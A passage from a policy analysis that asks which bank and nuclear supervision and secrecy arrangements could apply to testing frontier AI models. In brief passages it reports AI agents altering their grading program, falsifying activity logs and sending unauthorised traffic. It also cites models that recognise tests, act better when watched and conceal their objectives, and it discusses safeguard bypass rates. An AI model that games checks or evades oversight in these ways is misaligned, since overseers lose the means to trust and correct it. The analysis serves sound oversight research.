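She also objects to the company controlling the arrangement. If a company picks its evaluators, decides what they see and can ignore their conclusions, she thinks it has set up something very like an internal compliance department, which it could do without the government's help. It cannot then expect the credibility that comes from giving up control.

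Deborah Raji, who researches AI audits at Berkeley, said people suspect METR of financial and ideological ties to the leading developers, from which it has also recruited staff. She praised METR for publishing the details of its contract with OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face hack, but said the contract showed that OpenAI decided what METR could examine and which findings it could publish. She thinks an independent body should make those choices, and she calls an audit with no consequences for the company "audit washing".

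Ziegler replied that early access had not compromised his firm's independence because developers wanted to learn about their problems. That may be true of ordinary faults, which cost a developer money, but it is less reassuring when a finding would delay a valuable release. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, accepted that AI companies cannot be left to assess themselves and said Anthropic wanted to work with the government on a solution.

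Hill's first two reasons count against evaluators without legal powers or standards, but much less against a statute that would supply both. She doubts that the banking model works perfectly even with full powers, but said that anyone who believes AI could destroy society should want an independent supervisor able to pull the plug.

### Supervision by contract

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose giving evaluators that power without waiting for a law. AI companies would sign a contract that let a supervisor inside each company stop it from starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment.

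The companies would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its own supervisor directly. The paper presents this as the way bank supervision is funded, which is only roughly right. Banks' fees pay for OCC examinations, but a bank cannot withhold its fee because it dislikes a report. A supervisor with a concern would go first to a named manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step.

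This proposal has the most detailed secrecy rules of the group. For every major decision, the company would record the evidence, who objected, who decided and what happened. The supervisor would read the whole record. The public would learn that the record existed, who made the decision, whether anybody had challenged it and how it turned out. Objectors' names would stay confidential to protect junior staff. The company could withhold other details only for a stated reason and period, and could never hide that the record existed.

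Bank supervision also began partly by agreement. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined members that were the subject of rumours and published what it found. In a general panic, however, it published only combined figures for its members, to avoid exposing the weak ones.

The obvious weakness is that a company could leave the contract, or move its work abroad, if a stop threatened years of its work. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit this and see the contract as a step towards a law. They propose that the blocking power take effect only after enough companies have signed, so that the first to sign do not fall behind. The public also could not use FOIA to request a private supervisor's files, a problem they do not discuss. Three of the authors work on tools for reviewing decisions and might benefit if companies had to keep such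 records.

### Confidential filings and an annual report

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government itself to supervise AI developers. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes supervising companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have begun training a model above California's computing threshold. A federal regulator would set minimum safety standards and publish every company's safety framework. Government staff would test the models, and a permanent team modelled on the Federal Reserve's would examine each company's practices.

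Companies would also report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had handed over to AI. The reports would include figures such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of that work's output that people checked. Companies would have to file another report within four business days of a major change.

The filings would be confidential, and FOIA's exemptions would protect any trade secrets in them. Companies would publish summaries only of the part on safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers more useful to the public and less commercially sensitive than the rest. The government would publish an annual report combining the companies' figures. Like California's planned report on incidents, it might contain little because it would cover so few companies.

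ARI adapted this timetable from the quarterly and four-day reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Those reports are public because they are meant to inform investors. Under ARI's plan, only officials could read most of the equivalent AI reports, so the public would depend on those officials to notice a dangerous trend. ARI also does not say whether the public would learn that a company had failed an examination.

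### The briefing on Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the chair of the Federal Reserve, privately warned the heads of five large banks about Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. Anthropic had decided not to release the model to the public for that reason. Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* reported that regulators class all the invited banks as systemically important.

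The officials published no account of the meeting. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, later told Reuters that the officials had gone through the cyber risks to make sure the bankers knew about them, according to American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*. The risk managers' association GARP quoted the Federal Reserve's vice chair as saying that banks of all sizes had raised concerns about access to the model.

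Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, by Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, argues that the lack of a record could hurt the banks, because nobody could prove what the officials had told them. If hackers later broke into a bank, shareholders could claim that its directors had ignored a serious warning or that it had failed to tell investors about a known risk. The Federal Trade Commission could call its security unreasonable given what the bank had heard.

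Shah wants the bank regulators, the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency to issue joint guidance on four points:

- what kind of threat justifies a private briefing;
- which companies must attend, including some in energy and healthcare;
- a written summary for everyone who attends, which stays confidential under the bank examination privilege;
- a duty on each company to give the summary to its board's risk committee and record its response.

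Officials might prefer to leave no record, because litigants can demand documents and a written warning could limit what the agencies can do next time. Shah replies that lawyers at each bank are already writing their own versions of what the meeting required, and the agencies can't see or correct them.

That is a good argument for a summary, but the privilege may not suit a summary, because a description of what a model can do is mostly fact rather than official opinion. A bank might also need the agency's consent, or a court order, to use the summary in its own defence. Courts created the privilege for bank supervision, and it is doubtful that it would cover a warning to a hospital company.

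### Capture and private discretion

Critics of supervision often worry about regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they oversee. An official may hope for a well-paid job at one of these companies, or may adopt its outlook after years of daily contact. Wills accepts that AI companies' high salaries and greater expertise make this risk acute.

Supervisors can also become dependent on the companies that give them access. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve lacked access to the model for at least three months after it warned the banks. A supervisor with a legal right to inspect would depend less on the company's goodwill.

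Regulators in other industries have tried remedies such as moving supervisors to a different company every few years, making them wait before taking a job in the industry, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. ARI would add a limit on how much of a private evaluator's income could come from one developer. But when supervisors rotate, the team loses their knowledge of the company, which was the reason for having a dedicated team.

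Supervisors often promise companies confidentiality in return for cooperation, which makes capture harder to detect. It could also hide officials who are too harsh or who favour one company. ARI would therefore tie officials' discretion to criteria in a statute. An emergency order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. ARI also claims that the Trump administration already regularly blocks model releases on unspecified criteria. If so, companies would face official discretion even without formal supervision.

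Courts are much better at restraining officials who act than at dealing with those who do nothing. The Swiss regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, and it used many of its powers but never the strongest. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require supervisors to record their decisions not to act, so that somebody could review them. Such a rule might have made it harder for Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors to keep putting off a downgrade.

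### No agreed measure of danger

Bank supervisors can calculate a capital ratio, and nuclear regulators can estimate how often a reactor core is likely to suffer damage. AI supervisors have no agreed equivalent. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Supporters of supervision reply that this uncertainty is a reason to prefer flexible supervisors to fixed rules. This is only partly convincing, because a supervisor without a standard may struggle to justify stopping anything. Christina Ho, a former member of the US board that oversees company auditors, says very few people are now qualified to check both AI systems and the procedures for building them, according to 凤凰网.

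ARI distinguishes between whether a company follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. Examiners can check the first without a general measure of danger, but for the second they need such a measure, or at least a defensible judgement. Supervision could begin with the first question, although a company could then pass by following a weak framework.

Even full access may not be enough. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised internet traffic from their AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

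### Would supervision protect the largest companies?

Hill warns that continuous supervision is costly and that large companies can bear the cost more easily than new competitors. Other critics suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI are using safety fears to obtain regulation that would shield them from competition and legal liability.

Proposals usually answer the complaint about competition by exempting smaller firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan would exempt any company that spends less than $1 billion a year on advanced AI, while one that spends $200 million could fall under ARI's plan. But the exemption ends just as a growing company becomes a serious competitor, and a high threshold could miss a cheap but dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be insufficient if dangerous abilities spread widely. ARI would not give supervised companies any immunity from lawsuits.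 This answers the complaint about liability better than the one about competition.

### Where AI differs from banks and reactors

Rosenbacke and colleagues favour something like bank supervision but acknowledge that AI differs from older industries. Frontier AI changes faster, and a developer could move work beyond a national supervisor's reach. Some mistakes are also permanent. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, but no regulator can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

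Another difference is that an AI system may understand how people are checking it and act to defeat the check. During OpenAI's tests in 2026, AI agents altered the program grading them and falsified their own activity logs. Bank managers can also mislead an examiner, but the loans themselves can't act to deceive anyone. A supervisor of AI developers would need records that the model could not change, even if the company were completely honest.

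## Which banking and nuclear arrangements could transfer to AI?

Each banking or nuclear arrangement depends on a condition in its own industry. For example, depositors can empty a bank in a day, and a nuclear plant can replace a faulty camera. If AI doesn't meet that condition, copying the arrangement may bring the secrecy without the benefit.

### Protected candour

Bank examiners promise confidentiality, but they can also compel a bank to open its books. Most officials who test AI models have no such power. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. That part of the order does not authorise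 compulsory licensing. According to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026), the White House finalised the scheme in early August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies.

Developers can also refuse to give testers access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the UK AI Security Institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. It would have been Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The institute did publish results for two OpenAI models in December, so access is possible but depends on the developer.

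Testers who rely on a developer's goodwill need to promise confidentiality more than bank examiners do, but they also have more reason to keep quiet about what they find. The promise should therefore cover what the developer's staff say in confidence, such as an engineer's doubts about a release, but it need not cover a failure rate the testers measured, because that measurement didn't depend on staff being candid.

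### Privileged papers

A developer that shows its lawyers' advice to a government tester risks losing legal privilege over it, a risk that banks no longer face. K&L Gates cites *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), in which the federal appeals court for the western states held that disclosure to the government waives privilege "as to the world at large". The court covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

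A developer might argue that it had no real choice about disclosing privileged papers. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology made that argument after giving such papers to a Defense Department auditor. Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* quotes the appeals court's reply that the disclosure was voluntary, even if the institute had made its choice when it became a defence contractor. A developer in a voluntary testing scheme would have an even weaker argument.

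The non-waiver rule spares banks this risk, and it also helps their regulators. According to JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*, bank regulators can interview a bank's in-house lawyers fully, whereas privilege usually limits such interviews in investigations by the Justice Department or the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI company's lawyers may know whether the company thought a release broke its own safety framework.

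This rule is not specific to banking. Federal courts apply federal privilege law to federal claims, so California could not provide the full protection by itself, and Congress would have to extend the rule.

New York may be an exception, because its AI office will sit inside the department that supervises the state's banks. The banking statute covers the "submission by any person of any information" to a state bank supervisor during its supervisory or regulatory work, so a developer could argue that the statute already protects papers it gives that office. A judge might well answer that Congress intended the statute only for banking.

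### Does an AI developer face anything like a bank run?

The ban on banks disclosing their own examination findings makes most sense if disclosure could start a run. Depositors run because those who withdraw first are most likely to be paid.

An AI developer's customers buy a service and, apart from some prepaid credit, have no balance to withdraw. A customer who leaves does no immediate harm to those who stay. Anthropic also has plenty of cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus for the company's planned share sale as showing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

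The company had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, about six times its cash. If customers and investors lost confidence for long enough, it might be unable to pay. But computing contracts typically run for years, which leaves more time to raise money or renegotiate than the two days Silicon Valley Bank had.

Bad news could still cost a developer sales. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon may lead customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies in other industries have to accept that risk. The federal road safety agency, for example, crashes cars into walls and publishes the results (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

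Employees can leave faster than customers. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within days more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit. That dispute was about who ran the company, so it is weak evidence that employees would react the same way to a failed safety test.

The closest equivalent to a bank run would be attackers rushing to exploit a weakness before the developer repairs it. That risk supports the nuclear argument for secrecy, not the banking one. It justifies temporarily withholding the technical details, but not stopping a company from admitting that a safeguard failed.

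### Would a gag fit investor and whistleblower law?

A gag would also conflict with what developers must tell investors. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus concern risks. According to Nolan, the company disclosed that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

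Under secrecy rules like those for bank examinations, Anthropic could still present a claim about its model as its own opinion, but it could not tell investors that a government tester had confirmed it. Banks can usually disclose their loan losses without revealing the examiner's view, because the losses exist whatever the examiner thinks of them. With an AI test, the tester's measurement may be the only evidence. A developer could repeat the test and disclose its own result, but this might reveal what the tester was looking for.

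Whistleblower law conflicts less with secrecy, because a secrecy rule can include an exception for it. California forbids developers to use contracts that stop certain safety staff from warning the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Federal law similarly protects bank employees who report violations to the banking agencies.

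These channels lead to officials, and this part of SB 53 would not protect an employee who took the same evidence to a newspaper. If the company were also barred from disclosing it, the public would depend entirely on officials to pass on the warning.

### Named results on a common test

The Federal Reserve can publish useful comparisons of large banks because they have to take the same stress test. In 2009, weak banks could also draw on a rescue fund.

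AI developers need a rescue fund less than banks do. A company whose model fails a test can usually restrict the model or delay its release, which costs money but rarely threatens the company's survival. Getting every developer to take the test is harder, and governments could do it only by making the test compulsory.

A tester must also be free to publish. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in June that the administration had told the US government's AI testing centre to stop publishing reports on leading models. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. The centre, formerly CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and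 no permanent leader. Two former officials said its officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

The executive order does create a common test, but the test is classified. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The voluntary scheme that depends on this decision was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Developers may learn their own results, but customers and investors cannot compare results across developers.

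Comparing AI models fairly is also difficult. A published ranking would mean little unless each model had the same access, the same number of attempts and equally skilled testers.

### Do published AI tests lose their value?

Barr expects banks to game the stress test once they know its models. AI tests are more vulnerable to this problem because the questions can enter an AI model's training data without anyone meaning to cheat.

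In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam looked for signs that models had memorized parts of a benchmark that asks them to fix real bugs in public software. They gave models only the description of a bug, without the list of files in the software, and asked which file contained it. Models named the right file up to 76% of the time for bugs in the benchmark, but at most 53% for bugs in software outside it. The gap suggests that some of the benchmark scores came from memory, though the two sets of software may also have differed in other ways.

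Models can also recognise an unfamiliar test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Later models may well do better.

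A model's ability to recognize a test matters if the model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. Anthropic found some evidence of this in 2025. When its researchers suppressed the internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some cases.

Keeping test questions secret from developers helps prevent models from memorising the answers. In July, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced a programme that runs volunteers' models on data the developers have not seen, in a closed environment, with common scoring. According to NIST, the first three tasks concern image analysis, so the programme does not yet cover dangerous abilities. A model may still recognise that it is being tested, because an unseen question can look artificial. To prevent this, testers need tasks that closely resemble real use.

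If the whole test is secret, outsiders cannot check the tester's work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this criticism of the executive order, because it lets the NSA's director both set the classified threshold and decide which models meet it. The federation wants government-funded research centres to act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they would not rely on developers' money. The federation concedes that this would take extra time and resources, but considers that manageable.

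A tester could publish the number of trials, the scoring rules and the access it had, and keep questions secret only until it had replaced them. If a failed test can block a release, developers have a claim to know the rules, much as banks do when a stress test sets their capital requirements, but they don't need to see the questions in advance.

### A narrow class of attack-relevant facts

Congress could list the facts about AI systems that would help an attacker, as it did for nuclear plants in section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act. The list might include working methods for bypassing safeguards, test answers that would help someone build a weapon, and detailed plans for protecting a model's weights. Everything else in a test report would follow the ordinary disclosure rules. California instead keeps whole incident reports secret, and the Erwin uranium spill shows the danger of this.

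Nuclear secrecy rules work partly because few people can learn a plant's secrets without help from the plant or the regulator. But anyone with an account can discover a weakness in a public AI model, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can study it privately.

The NRC's rules bind anyone who produces or acquires safeguards information. An AI law that did the same could stop independent researchers from publishing their own discoveries, and would probably face a First Amendment challenge. The duty of secrecy should instead bind officials, developers and people who receive the information from them.

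An AI list would also go out of date faster than a list of locks and guard posts. A bypass method for a withdrawn model may be harmless, or it may still work on the replacement. The law would need to require regular reviews of the list, which the SGI rules do not.

### Public files by default

A nuclear licensing docket is useful because it leads to a decision that people can contest. No American agency licenses AI models, so an AI docket would have no equivalent case to document.

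Outsiders can request federal testing records under FOIA, but they may have to sue for them. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the voluntary testing scheme and reached an agreement in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The most detailed public document about an AI developer may now be one written for investors. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that companies should publish a second prospectus about risks to the public. The two kinds of risk differ because a model that helped someone harm strangers might cost shareholders very little if nobody could trace the harm to the company.

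The NRC's default of publishing documents could still work without licences if it applied to test reports. The tester would remove only the facts on the protected list and publish the rest of each report. If a government later began approving AI releases, it should publish its reasons and evidence too.

### Grades without details

The NRC can publish a colour-coded grade for a plant's security without revealing how to get past its guards. Publishing grades should be easier with AI. A poor grade might tell attackers which model to try first, but they can already test public models easily themselves. If the tester found a dangerous weakness, it could briefly withhold the grade while the developer added a temporary safeguard.

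Grades for AI safeguards have to distinguish serious failures from trivial ones, which the NRC's grades seldom do. An AI tester could do so by setting the boundaries in advance, for example with separate grades for safeguards that failed in under 5%, 5% to 25%, and more than 25% of trials. The tester would also have to report how hard it tried to defeat the safeguards, because a safeguard that stops beginners may fail against experts.

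### Can a developer repair an AI weakness?

A nuclear site can remove a weakness by replacing a camera that fails in heavy rain, but repairing an AI safeguard usually only makes it harder to bypass. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested. The time needed to do so had risen from about 10 minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later.

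If a safeguard holds in all 50 trials of a retest, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. Even at a 2% failure rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of getting past the safeguard at least once. A weakness can therefore count as repaired only if the failure rate has fallen below a level set in advance. The developer also has to test again after each major change to the model, because a change that improves one ability can bring back an old weakness.

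A weakness in one company's AI model may also exist in its rivals' models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that weaknesses they had discovered in freely downloadable models also appeared in commercial products from several companies. Similarly, before the NRC discloses a weakness that one nuclear plant has corrected, it has to consider whether other plants have it too.

An AI tester can find out who else is affected by a flaw more easily than the NRC can, because it can run the same tests on other companies' models without a site visit. The developer of a downloadable model can improve the next version but cannot repair the copies people already have, so if officials waited until every copy was safe, they would never publish their findings about that model.

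### How software-flaw disclosure handles delay

Security researchers have long dealt with flaws that are dangerous both to publish and to hide. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. If the maker misses the deadline, the team generally publishes anyway.

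In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which, about a week after reporting a flaw, it names the affected product and its maker and gives the date of the report and the deadline, but withholds the technical details. The NRC's cover letters reveal about as much, but they have no deadline.

Flaws shared by competitors take longer to repair. Researchers told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws later called Spectre and Meltdown in June 2017. The companies planned to announce them on 9 January 2018, but outsiders worked out enough that the news broke about a week early. The seven months of secrecy gave the companies time to prepare repairs, but Intel had not told the US government's computer emergency team, which learned of the flaws from the news.

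Executive Order 14409 creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of software vulnerabilities. As written, the clearinghouse's remit does not cover failures of a model's safeguards. Several leading developers agreed in 2025 to share information about weaknesses and threats through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The agreement helps rivals fix weaknesses they share, but it sets no deadline for informing the public.

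AI developers need less time than software makers to distribute a fix, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it for everyone at once, while millions of people may have to install a software fix. Users also don't need the technical details to protect themselves. A tester could therefore publish a grade within days, warn other affected developers in confidence, and give a general account after 90 days even if the repair had failed. It could keep a working bypass method secret for longer and set a date to review that decision.

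### Checked outsiders

A closed nuclear hearing requires a case, a judge and outsiders who have passed background checks, and AI has no equivalent case. The timing would not fit either, since the Paducah order allows 180 days to file a proposed protective order for Safeguards Information (SGI), while the executive order limits early government access to 30 days.

Governments could vet a standing group of outside specialists in advance. The group could read the full test report, question the tester and publish a short opinion on whether the grade was fair. METR does something similar at Anthropic, but at the company's invitation. An official group would need a legal right to see the report, and someone other than the tester would need to settle disputes over access, as a Nuclear Regulatory Commission judge can.

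The group would also need public membership criteria, because critics would have little reason to trust it if the government chose its members in secret. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the government has published no criteria for the "trusted partners" who may receive early access to frontier models.

### A worked case: 40 failures in 50 trials

Suppose a publicly traded company called Larkfield sells access to an AI model. On 1 March 2027, a government tester tells Larkfield that the model's safeguard against requests for help with weapons failed in 40 of 50 trials (80%). If the trials were independent and typical, the true failure rate is probably between 66% and 90%. Nobody has been hurt. Larkfield repairs the safeguard by 15 April, and the tester confirms the improvement. Larkfield releases a new model on 1 June. Two rivals use similar safeguards.

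Under the rules for confidential supervisory information (CSI), the tester's report is secret, so Larkfield can use it to repair the safeguard but cannot publish it. The tester could check the rivals for the same fault without naming Larkfield. Investors would hear nothing about the finding, although Larkfield would still have to avoid misleading them about its safeguards. If the OCC's proposed 25-year rule applied, the public could request the report in March 2052.

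Under stress-test rules, the tester would publish figures for every named developer in late June, so readers could see whether 80% was unusually bad. But Larkfield would have repaired the safeguard ten weeks earlier, so the figure would be out of date unless the tester had run the trials again. If the test had taken place in May, the figure might have come out before the repair. Larkfield would also have seen a draft of the test the previous October and could have prepared the model for it.

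The NRC's approach would keep the details from the public while the weakness remained, although other developers might receive them in confidence if they needed to know. Because an attacker could exploit the weakness, the tester would hold its public letter until 15 April. The letter would disclose that testers had found a deficiency and that Larkfield had corrected it, but not the number of failures. A separate public mark might show that the finding was serious, or it might be green. Any fuller account would have to wait for an assessment of the other developers' safeguards.

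California's SB 53 would require little of Larkfield. The failed trial would not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident, because it caused no harm and the model did not deceive its developer outside a test. On 1 June, Larkfield would have to publish a transparency report for the new model, summarising the risk assessments made under the company's own framework, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The report might not include the March trials of the old model.

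Larkfield could publish the full result on 1 March. Whether or not it did, it could not make materially misleading claims about catastrophic risk, and its safety staff could warn the attorney general if they reasonably believed the danger was specific and substantial. But SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the testing agreement forbade Larkfield to reveal the result, the company might have to leave it out of the June report as well.

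| Rules | Larkfield | Rivals | Investors | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | Full finding, 1 March | Possibly a similar inquiry, without Larkfield's name | Nothing about the finding | The report on request in 2052, under the OCC's proposal |
| Stress test | Its own result, 1 March | Every developer's figure, late June | Every developer's figure, late June | Every developer's figure, late June |
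| NRC | Full finding, 1 March | Details in confidence, if they need to know | Notice of a corrected deficiency, 15 April | Notice of a corrected deficiency, 15 April |
| SB 53 | Whatever the tester shares, 1 March | Possibly a summary, 1 June | Possibly a summary, 1 June | Possibly a summary, 1 June |

### Verdicts

| Arrangement | Condition it depends on | Does AI meet it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
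| Protected candour | Officials can also demand the files | Mostly not | Transfers if changed: protect frank remarks, not measured results, and give officials a right to look |
| Non-waiver of privilege | Officials have a use for privileged papers | Yes | Transfers, if Congress extends it |
| Gag on the firm | Bad news could cause a run | No | Does not transfer |
| Named results on a common test | Every large firm takes the test and the tester can publish | Not yet | Transfers if changed: make the test compulsory and repeat it after repairs |
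| Published test method | Firms cannot easily learn to pass without becoming safer | No | Transfers if changed: publish the scoring and conditions, but seal the current questions |
| Narrow class of protected facts | Outsiders seldom discover the facts themselves | Only partly | Transfers if changed: exempt independent discoveries and review the list regularly |
| Public files by default | Officials make a decision that people can contest | Not in the US | Transfers if changed: apply it to test reports |
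| Grades without details | A grade gives attackers little help | Yes | Transfers, with grade boundaries set in advance |
| Release after repair | Repairs last and officials can find others with the same weakness | Only partly | Transfers if changed: warn rivals and set a deadline |
| Closed hearings | There is a case to hear and time to hear it | No | Does not transfer |
| Checked outsiders | Somebody independent can grant them access | Not yet | Transfers if changed: set up a standing group with a legal right to read test reports |
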